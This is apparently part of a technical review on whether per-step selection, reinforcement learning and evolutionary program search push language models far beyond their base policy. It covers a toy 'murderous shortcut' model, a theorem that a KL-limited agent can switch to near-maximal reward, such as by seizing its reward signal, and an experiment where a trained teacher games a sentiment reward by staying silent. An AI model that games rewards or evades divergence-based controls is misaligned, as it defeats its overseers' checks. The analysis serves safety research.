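An approximate evaluator could still guide a model towards something harmful. Suppose a damaging plan has 15 steps, and the base policy has a one-in-four chance of taking each step when it reaches it. The policy completes the whole plan about one time in a billion. One round of best-of-16 over whole plans raises this to at most one time in 67 million. Applying best-of-16 at each step raises it to 86% if the evaluator prefers the damaging candidate every time.

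The risk is much smaller if the harm depends on one very unlikely action. If deleting a database has a probability of at most one in a billion at any step, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in a billion. Over 15 steps, the total probability is at most 240 in a billion. Per-step selection can therefore reach a long plan made of fairly ordinary steps much more easily than a single action that the model almost never takes.

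### The murderous shortcut

A selector that looks ahead can get around this protection. A toy model from an alignment forum, the murderous shortcut game, shows how an extremely unlikely action can dominate successful plans. An agent builds a Lego tower with a human present and succeeds if it places a brick on each of N consecutive steps. On each step, it has a 1/4 chance of placing a normal brick, a 1/4 chance of placing a wobbly brick, and a probability p of murdering the human and placing a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. Safety training has reduced p to 10⁻²⁰. Selection then keeps only the plans that succeed.

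In one variant, wobbly bricks are acceptable. A successful step has probability 1/2 without murder and 1/2 + p with it, so the share of successful plans that contain no murder is

(1/2)ᴺ / (1/2 + p)ᴺ = 1 / (1 + 2p)ᴺ.

This falls to one half only after about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps.

In another variant, the human is clumsy and will knock over the tower if the agent uses a wobbly brick while the human is alive. A plan without murder now needs a normal brick every time, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ. If the murder first happens at step k, the agent needs k − 1 normal bricks before it, and afterwards any kind of brick will do. The probability of such a plan is

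(1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ · p · (1/2 + p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Adding this up for every k from 1 to N and dividing by (1/4)ᴺ gives the odds of murder among successful plans:

4p[(2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1] / (1 + 4p), or about 4p · 2ᴺ.

Murdering the human makes every later step twice as likely to succeed, so each extra step in the tower doubles the odds of murder. The probability of murder is 4% for a tower of 60 steps, 60% for 65, 98% for 70 and more than 99.9% for 75. If murder is made 1,000 times less likely, about ten more steps bring the odds back to where they were. To keep murder less likely than not for a 1,000-step tower, safety training would have to reduce p to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰².

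The result holds even if the human doesn't always knock over the tower. If each wobbly brick causes a collapse only one time in ten, murder overtakes the harmless plans at about 830 steps. The result depends on the action continuing to make success easier. The forum post suggests that an agent copying itself onto 1,000 servers could have this effect in real life for as long as the copies are running. Its writer also points out that the game leaves out oversight, the form of the agent's goals and any built-in tendency to favour some plans. He or she considers the result more interesting than directly concerning.

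The game also assumes a very powerful selector. At 65 steps, the base policy succeeds about one time in 5 × 10³⁸. Even the best of a billion complete plans sampled from it would almost certainly fail, and the chance that this plan includes a murder is below one in a billion. One-round sampling therefore can't reach the level of selection at which murder dominates.

Per-step selection doesn't automatically lead to murder either. An evaluator that looks only at the tower so far would score murder no higher than a normal brick, because both add one sound brick. To prefer murder, it would have to predict that the human will get in the way later. Even with perfect foresight, it can pick murder only if murder is among the candidates. To match the successful plans at 65 steps, it would have to choose murder on the first move about 30% of the time, or 3 × 10¹⁹ times as often as the base policy does.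 A procedure that samples candidates from that policy would need a comparable number of draws.

A planner that lists all four actions and calculates each one's chance of success would find the murder immediately. The game assumes that training makes the agent always succeed, but doesn't specify how training would find an action with probability 10⁻²⁰. The danger is therefore greatest for systems that can both foresee success and consider actions that the policy would almost never propose.

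### A small budget for a whole lifetime

Even a small limit on the total divergence over a trajectory, which covers all the steps together, can leave room for extreme behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They study an agent that maximises a reward under a limit on its KL divergence from a base model that has learned to imitate trusted people.

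Staying close to an imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose the trusted people never press a certain button, and the base model that imitates them presses it one time in a thousand. The imitation looks excellent, because the people's behaviour diverges from it by only 0.001 nats. But an agent that copies the base model exactly, with zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from the trusted people because it sometimes does something they never do.

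The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits, so short, simple hypotheses start with more weight. It then updates the weights as it observes people's actions.

Now take an event E that has never happened. For every hypothesis about human behaviour, there is a rival that makes exactly the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that people will start pursuing nearly the maximum possible reward. The rival needs extra program length of at most

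Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The terms cover the reward function U, a rule for recognising E, and the product of a target reward v and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a high-reward policy.

A hypothesis and its rival disagree only after E, so no observation before E can separate them. The imitator must therefore give the rivals at least about 2^(−Δ) times as much weight as the originals, even if real people would never behave as the rivals predict. An agent can wait for E and then switch to the high-reward policy with a total divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. The divergence doesn't keep growing with later actions, because the imitator comes to expect the new behaviour once it has started.

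Cohen and colleagues conclude that the safe budget can increase only extremely slowly with more training data. As the imitator gains experience, the simplest event it has never seen becomes more complex, so K(E) rises. But they prove that this rise is slower than any computable function that grows without limit.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but an agent still has to be capable enough to find it. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad, for example because the agent can get it only by taking control of its own reward signal. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to any real language model. The code for the search, which includes a search tree and Bayes' rule, would probably take hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language. That is small for a lifetime of actions but large compared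 with the 10 or 20 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base model and the student in a conversation. A copy of the model was trained to play the teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the total divergence from the base model over that length was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

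With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral, so each earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in extra turns. Most of the KL divergence came early on, and staying silent after that added little. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy but could not always get the student to reply with silence.

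A budget of 10 nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain so much silence, so they think the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget lowered the average divergence allowed per token, but empty replies stayed as common in the 10-nat runs and became more common in the 20-nat runs.

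These results are modest, since the teacher became unhelpful rather than dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. But they did see an agent use a small budget to lock in a simple behaviour that the base model rarely produces but easily continues.

Best-of-4 selection reaches 10 nats after about 16 steps and 20 nats after about 31, so long chains can easily exceed the budgets in this experiment. But the trained teacher could use most of its budget on a few tokens, while best-of-4 can make any particular step at most four times as likely. To reach the same silence, per-step selection would therefore have to go through a series of steps that the base policy already takes fairly often.

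Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people do, so a limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from those people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, in which case the agent should sometimes ask for help instead of acting. Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator for a modern language model.

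### Long reasoning with no selector

Even without selection between steps, one long sequence of steps can be exponentially more useful than many short ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Let Me Think!* for chains of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In their task, the model receives a starting point, two possible destinations and a list of connections between points in a network. The network has two separate parts, and the model has to decide which destination is in the same part as the starting point.

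In one theorem, Mirtaheri and colleagues compare a single long chain with a majority vote over many very short ones. A transformer, the standard design for language models, performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so to follow a long path through a network it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. They prove that a single chain can solve the task if its length grows polynomially with the size of the network. If the chains have a fixed maximum length, a majority vote over even polynomially many of them does essentially no better than guessing.

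The proof assumes that L is not contained in TC⁰, which is a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, and TC⁰ is a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A transformer with a short chain falls into TC⁰, and so does a majority vote over many of them.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also obtain an exponential gap by assuming that each reasoning step can examine only the neighbours of a point the chain has already found. They construct a network of d junctions in series, each offering a short route and one twice as long. A chain with enough steps to take the long routes nearly always succeeds. A chain limited to slightly less than 1.5 times the length of the shortest path succeeds only if it happens to choose the short route unusually often, so a majority vote over such chains needs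 a number of runs that grows exponentially with d.

They trained small transformers on similar networks that also had dead ends. A model that learned to explore and backtrack solved the five-junction version perfectly. One trained only on shortest paths failed every time when it always took its most likely token, because it couldn't tell which route was short and didn't recover from wrong turns. Its success rate across networks of different depths roughly followed the chance of guessing every turn correctly, which is one in 768 for five junctions. At that rate, it would need about 1,800 independent chains for a 90% chance of finding at least one valid path.

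Without selection, the chain has zero divergence from the policy, however long it gets. Its advantage comes from the extra steps, which let the model calculate things it can't calculate in a short answer. Best-of-4 at each line works differently, because an evaluator repeatedly overrides what the policy would have done.

In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, drawing more samples became a better use of compute than lengthening the chains once the chains were long enough, and other kinds of problem may need a different balance. Their result still shows that tests of short answers can seriously underestimate what a model can do in practice. A developer who measures how rarely a model solves a problem in 100 tokens learns little about how often the same model, with no evaluator, would solve it in 10,000.

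## The case that the policy still governs repeated search

The exponential figures for repeated selection assume that the evaluator has meaningfully different options at every step. In a language-model search, the policy writes all the options. If it writes the same line four times, choosing among the copies has no effect, however often the procedure repeats. On the optimistic reading, this happens most of the time, so long chains stay close to what the policy would have written without selection and stop improving at the limit of the policy's knowledge.

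### Learned proposals and fresh search

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It rests on the distinction, mentioned in the first section, between what he calls direct optimisation, which searches afresh for the best answer to each problem, and amortised optimisation, which applies a learned mapping from problems to solutions. A chess program that searches through possible moves before each turn is a direct optimiser. A network trained on millions of games that picks its moves without searching is an amortised one. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but each later move takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

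With more computing power, a direct optimiser searches deeper, and with enough it can arrive at a solution unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimiser instead becomes a better model of its training data. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The data contains only people's guesses about what such a book might say, so a more accurate model of the data would imitate those guesses more accurately. He expects an amortised system's behaviour to concentrate around its previous behaviour, and sees wrong generalisation as its main risk.

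A loop that samples from a model and keeps the best-scoring output fits neither category. Commenters on Millidge's argument pointed out that people can build a direct optimiser on top of an amortised one, in the style of AutoGPT, an early program that repeatedly called a language model to pursue a goal. One imagined a planner that gets a few abstract plans from a model, predicts how each would turn out, picks one, and then plans the details in the same way. Another objected that modelling a distribution doesn't make a system benign, because almost any task, including acting like a superintelligence, can be phrased as modelling some distribution.

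Millidge accepts that hybrids work well and expects advanced AI to be one, though mainly amortised. The Go program AlphaGo was a hybrid in which a learned network suggested moves and a search explored what could follow. The open question is how much the search adds. AlphaGo had the exact rules of Go and could look many moves ahead. A typical language-model loop has a handful of candidates and an imperfect score, so its results depend much more on the learned policy.

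### When most steps offer no choice

Suppose that at each step of a program, the policy gives one option a probability of 99%. Four samples will all be that option 96% of the time. In the worst case, the evaluator prefers anything else, and the chance of an unusual choice rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The divergence for that step is

0.039 × ln(0.039/0.01) + 0.961 × ln(0.961/0.99) ≈ 0.025 nats.

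Over 100 such steps, best-of-4 moves the model a total of 2.5 nats from its usual behaviour, about the same as the limit for a single best-of-32 selection. The total would be 63.6 nats if the model had many plausible options at every step.

If ε is the small probability of an unusual choice, best-of-n adds at most about

ε (n ln n − n + 1)

nats per step, which is 2.5ε for n = 4. The total is therefore about 2.5 nats for every unusual choice that the policy would be expected to make unaided. The 100-step program has one. A piece of reasoning with 6,000 tokens, each with a 1% chance of something unusual, has 60, and selecting at every token could move the policy by about 150 nats. The low figure depends on the chain being short as well as predictable. A few open steps also make a difference: if four of the 100 steps are wide open, the limit doubles to about 5 nats.

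The total KL divergence can also stay small while some rare outcomes become much more common, because it is an average over what the selected policy usually does. Each unusual choice is still 3.9 times as likely as before, and these factors multiply. Without selection, the policy makes ten or more unusual choices in the 100-step program about one time in 13 million. With best-of-4 and an evaluator that always prefers unusual choices, it does so about one time in 160, an 80,000-fold increase. A single best-of-32 has the same limit in nats but can't make any outcome more than 32 times as likely.

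An optimist can reply that the starting probability usually shrinks faster than the multiplier grows. A plan that needs ten particular choices at ten particular steps, each with a probability of 1%, has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰. Best-of-4 at each step raises that to about 10⁻¹⁴, which is still negligible. The worrying outcomes are those that many different combinations of unusual choices can produce, such as a program strange enough to defeat its reviewers.

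The calculation also assumes that the policy stays predictable along the path that selection takes. After a few odd lines, the next line might be much less certain, or the model might return to something ordinary.

### Rewriting a program 300 times

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested what happens to a program when a model rewrites it repeatedly and nothing selects among the outputs. They asked a model to change a short program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, with every valid rewrite replacing the program before it. The programs steer an agent around a grid, using a small language with actions such as turning left and tests such as whether there is a wall ahead. Program-search systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also have a model rewrite programs repeatedly, but they use an evaluator to choose which ones to build on.

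They counted the distinct programs and distinct skeletons that each chain visited. A skeleton is the program's structure with the particular actions, directions and tests blanked out, so changing "left" to "right" gives a new program with the same skeleton. For comparison, they ran a classical method that replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs, giving 150 chains. Random mutation visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain. The median chain driven by the model visited about 10 skeletons, and 87% of these chains visited fewer than 20. Most chains stopped finding much that was new within 50 to 100 steps, and one alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps.

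The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the prompts 30 more times each. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. Some of the convergence may therefore have happened because the prompt asked for small changes. However, 300 small changes could have added up to a large one, and they usually didn't. Similar wordings also sometimes gave very different results, so it is hard to predict which prompts will keep a model exploring.

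The variety of programs also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs, counting the first, and 225 skeletons. These comparisons are tentative because each model had only one chain per prompt, but both models tested with and without reasoning produced more varied programs with it.

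The procedure accepted every valid rewrite, so these chains involve essentially no selection. They suggest that repetition alone tends to return a model to familiar forms rather than lead it to unusual ones. An evaluator might counteract this tendency quite easily. If one rewrite in 15 has a new structure and the evaluator keeps the useful ones, each of those becomes the starting point for the next search. Gurkan and colleagues leave the effect of selection open. They also measured only how programs were written, and programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently.

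### Greedy proposals and unfamiliar languages

In one set of experiments, Redko and colleagues gave three language models 50 tries to find the lowest point of an unknown mathematical function. The models saw only the allowed range and, as feedback, the results of their earlier tries. The researchers compared them with a tree search that used the same models to propose points, and with CMA-ES, a classical algorithm that draws points from a bell-shaped cloud and moves and reshapes the cloud as results come in.

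The table gives averages over the three models. Coverage is the share of the allowed range that the tries explored.

| Problems | Model's wins against CMA-ES | Coverage: model | Coverage: CMA-ES | Coverage: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented functions with many low points | 82 of 100 | 35% | 45% | 96% |
| Functions from physical systems | 40 of 100 | 22% | 71% | 96% |
| Standard benchmark, two dimensions | 26 of 48 | 26% | 37% | 83% |
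| Standard benchmark, five dimensions | 13 of 48 | 20% | 41% | 79% |

The models tended to move in a fairly straight line from one good point to a slightly better one. This worked when there were many good points to find, but not when the best point was isolated. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points with their scores and asked for the next five. The first proposal was always closest to the best point so far. Telling the models to act as Bayesian optimisers, which deliberately try uncertain areas as well as promising ones, didn't change this.

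More exploration didn't always lead to better results. Tree search covered nearly the whole range, but on average the plain models beat it on all four sets of problems, partly because of how Redko and colleagues configured it. Another hybrid, in which a language model could override the points that CMA-ES proposed and CMA-ES learned from the results, beat the plain models on every set except the first. Language models don't always cover a narrow range, either. On the invented functions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 71% of the range, more than CMA-ES did.

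The other experiments involved writing kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The models worked in the loop described in the first section, with a coder and two helpers, and wrote in either CUDA, a widely used language, or TVM IR, a much rarer one. The table gives the share of correct kernels after the first and fifth rounds, for the harder of two sets of problems with small inputs.

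| Model | CUDA | TVM IR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33% → 44% | 65% → 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% → 17% | 69% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35% → 56% | 77% → 49% |

Correctness in TVM IR also fell for all three models on the other sets of problems. It started high because the models received a working TVM program to speed up, whereas in CUDA they had to translate from Python. Redko and colleagues think that feedback helps only when a model knows the language well enough to use it. They caution that the two tasks differ in more than the language, so the experiment can't establish that unfamiliarity caused the decline. The decline was also possible only because each new version replaced the previous one. A loop that tested each kernel and kept the last correct one would have prevented it.

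The models' habits persisted even when the prompt gave a reason to change them. Redko and colleagues told two of the models the exact input size each kernel would handle, which affects the kernel's best settings. For matrix multiplication, three distinct values still covered up to 78% of the kernels, and such generic settings made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they could have been. On small inputs, the models lost on 65–71% of kernels to a classical search tool that updates its predictions of which variants will be fast. On standard sizes, the models and the tool were about even.

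Five rounds of feedback improved more kernels than five independent attempts followed by a sixth that drew on all of them, except in CUDA at standard sizes, where the two did about equally well. This counts against the optimistic reading, because feedback adds something that parallel sampling doesn't. But even in TVM IR, the loop improved some kernels while breaking others, and the policy strongly affects whether the result is better overall.

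Redko and colleagues also found that the models' next-token probabilities were more spread out in TVM IR than in CUDA. The calculation about predictable steps is therefore most reassuring for languages the model knows well. In an unfamiliar language like TVM IR, fewer steps are predictable, so selection can move the policy further, but the options to select from are also worse.

### More search without more distance

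A procedure can consult an evaluator thousands of times in sequence without moving further and further from the policy. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, describe one called QAlign. The model first writes a complete answer. QAlign picks a random position in it, keeps the text before that position and has the model rewrite the rest. If y is the old answer, y′ the new one, r the proxy score and |y| the length in tokens, QAlign accepts the new answer with probability

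min{1, exp[(r(y′) − r(y))/β] · |y|/|y′|}.

Otherwise it keeps the old one. Either way, it then repeats the process. The number β controls how readily it accepts a lower score. The length ratio corrects for each position being a less likely starting point in a longer answer.

After many rounds, the chain visits each answer with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the base policy. This is the base distribution reweighted to favour high scores, and it doesn't depend on the number of rounds. More computation only brings the samples closer to it. It is also the distribution that a common form of training aims at, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, proved for reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from the base policy.

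QAlign avoids compounding because it sometimes accepts a worse answer. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers of equal length, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the chain always accepts a move to the better answer and accepts a move back 37% of the time. The probability of the better answer settles at 73%, which is 0.11 nats from the base policy, and is still there after a million rounds. Best-of-n would reach 99.9% with ten samples.

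Bounded scores put a firm limit on the distance from the base policy. If the scores span a range R, no answer at any round becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the base policy, or about 55 times when R = 2 and β = 0.5. Faria and Smith show that, under fairly strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates the same formula with a β that shrinks as n grows, so drawing more samples changes the target itself.

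For questions with a definite answer, QAlign returns the most common answer along the chain. This vote moves the result further than the limit suggests, because an answer with 40% of the probability under the target distribution and no close rival will win almost every time. But the vote won't promote an answer that is rare under the target.

In one test, Faria and Smith used a model with 8 billion parameters, a general reward model and 1,024 samples per question, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, misleading questions and instruction-following. Best-of-n averaged 53.5%, a plain majority vote 62.3% and QAlign 67.1%. Much of QAlign's advantage over best-of-n may come from voting, since the majority vote beat best-of-n without using the reward model. QAlign also beat a vote weighted by exp(r/β), which averaged 59.2%. The weighted vote has the same target as QAlign but uses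 independent samples from the base policy. It works poorly when the base policy rarely writes high-scoring answers, because it can't use the ones it finds to guide later samples.

With a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. On altered versions of the same problems, where the reward model was less reliable, QAlign only matched a plain majority vote. A fixed target therefore removes the danger of searching for too long, but someone still has to choose β, and a small enough β makes the target favour the highest-scoring answers almost exclusively.

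### Whether training only sharpens the base model

Reinforcement learning is repeated selection in which the results of each round update the model's weights. In the version common for mathematics and programming, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The next round samples from the changed policy. A commenter on Millidge's distinction described this kind of training as doing in advance the search that best-of-n would otherwise do for every question. If repeated selection can take a model far beyond its base policy, we should see it in models trained this way.

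Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it doesn't. They compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Their mathematics tests covered models from two families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a quantitative test set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

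A model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that they could already do so. In their view, training makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new ones, and often loses some. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

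Their claim is about what a model can reach in practice. They attribute the limit to current training methods, and suggest that more training, better exploration or many-turn interaction with an environment might overcome it.

The limit, if it exists, may come from the training method. If every attempt at a problem fails, the checker gives them all the same score, so training has no successful attempt to make more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this diagnosis and the pass@k test, but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can enable a model to solve problems it previously could not solve at the same budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new lines of reasoning by improving the model's performance on the smaller tasks that make them up, which it can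 already sometimes do.

The second argument relies on the same multiplication that makes repeated selection powerful. Suppose a problem has 30 parts and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about one time in a billion. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each part to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 21% of the time. Each part has only become more reliable, but someone who samples a thousand attempts will now see full solutions that they would almost certainly not have seen before. "Sharpening" and "new ability" can therefore describe the same change, depending on whether one measures success on the parts or on the whole problem.

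Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find out which changes produce the gain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and tested it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% with one attempt per problem. They then changed the base model's sampling in different ways to see how much of the gain each change recovered.

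Power sampling, the most literal form of sharpening, recovered none of the gain on the hard problems, where it did no better than always taking the most likely token. It aims to raise the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescale, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On an easier set, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain for three pairs of models. The sampling procedure may explain part of the failure on the hard problems, since the share of responses with no final answer rose there from 12% to 22%.

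Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model worked much better. At each position, Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens differed, the hybrid used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The hybrid borrowed only about 4% of its tokens but scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

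The later tokens were harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's accuracy to less than half. Zhang and colleagues found that three quarters of the borrowed tokens in the successful hybrid solutions they examined were ordinary changes of wording.

The hybrid also complicates the finding that base models catch up. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once.

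| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns show the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported: the trained model's lead is gone by 256 attempts. The hybrid kept most of the accuracy improvement and much of the base model's variety. At 256 attempts it solved more problems than either model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Each hybrid attempt also takes more computation, because both models must run at every token. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created reasoning the base model could never produce, and a finite number of samples can't settle that question.

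Their result makes predictable steps less reassuring. The two models agree on the most likely token at about 96% of positions, but in a response of about 6,200 tokens they still disagree at about 250. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training changes its probabilities most, so an evaluator could concentrate on those positions. It would still have to recognise the right token, and that token would have to be among the base model's candidates.

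## Whether program search finds what repeated sampling cannot

If repeated selection takes a model far beyond its usual behaviour, a search that builds on its earlier results should find solutions that fresh sampling doesn't, but the two methods should give similar results if the policy still determines what the search finds. Program search is a good way to compare them because the evaluator is often reliable. The model writes a program, and a computer runs it and scores the answer with simple arithmetic.

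### The evolutionary loop

Later program-search systems followed the approach of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch used small language models and millions of samples to evolve a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. Google DeepMind (2025) calls it the first case in which functions written by language models helped discover new, provably correct knowledge about an open scientific problem.

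Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and the code that scores each attempt. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses a parent from a store of scored programs, favouring high scores but keeping some variety, and picks a few other programs as inspiration.
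2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and an instruction to improve the parent.
3. The model writes changes to the parent, which produce a new program.
4. A computer runs the new program and scores the result.
5. The new program goes into the store with its score, where it can become a parent.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, put this loop into symbols. In the notation of the earlier sections, if Dₜ is the store after t programs and C is the rule that turns it into a prompt, the next program x comes from

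x ~ π₀(· | C(Dₜ)).

Repeated sampling draws every program from π₀(· | x₀), where the prompt x₀ is fixed. Evolutionary search uses the same model weights, so any advantage it has must come from better prompts.

That advantage could be very large if the evaluator recognises every correct edit, because the search can then find the edits one at a time, like the switches of the combination lock that clicks.

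But repeated sampling doesn't have to make small edits. Each sample can be a whole program, and if the model writes a good one 2% of the time, 100 independent samples will include at least one good program 87% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the arithmetic of compounding which method is better on real problems.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method uses 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. Before AlphaEvolve, nobody in 56 years had found a method that used fewer than 49, worked for real or complex numbers, and could be applied recursively to larger matrices.

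Finding such a method amounts to splitting a three-dimensional array of numbers into a sum of simple pieces, with one piece per multiplication. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that looks for such a split by gradually adjusting numbers to reduce an error. The language model edited this program rather than writing down the method itself. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the smallest number of pieces it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate solution couldn't pass as an exact one.

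Fifteen mutations produced the winning program. These included changing the optimiser, adding random noise to help the search explore, and adding a penalty that pushed entries towards whole and half numbers. Each is a fairly ordinary idea in machine learning, but running the program produced a list of numbers that no mathematician had found.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributed by comparing the full system with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. They used matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both, the full system reached better average scores over three runs with the same amount of computing. They show the results as curves and call evolution's contribution significant.

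This is good evidence that building on earlier programs beats repeatedly editing a simple one, but it doesn't show how AlphaEvolve would compare with a model that writes each program from scratch. Removing background information from the prompts also made the results worse, as did using only a small model on the matrix problem, so evolution was one of several things that mattered.

On many of its other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve carried forward the best construction found so far as well as the code. Each new search program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve that construction. Fresh sampling has to repeat the earlier computation each time. Part of evolution's advantage on these problems may therefore come from saving numerical results, which a simpler system could also do.

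### Twenty dollars a problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling has the model write complete programs and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and has it write another batch. This second method doesn't favour high-scoring programs, so it builds on earlier results with almost no selection until the end.

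Each of the three methods had a budget of $20 per problem for access to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three used prompts with little expert knowledge. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, but AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | Better score | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
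|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
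| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. This supports the optimistic reading, since ShinkaEvolve has dozens of settings but hardly did better than repeated sampling.

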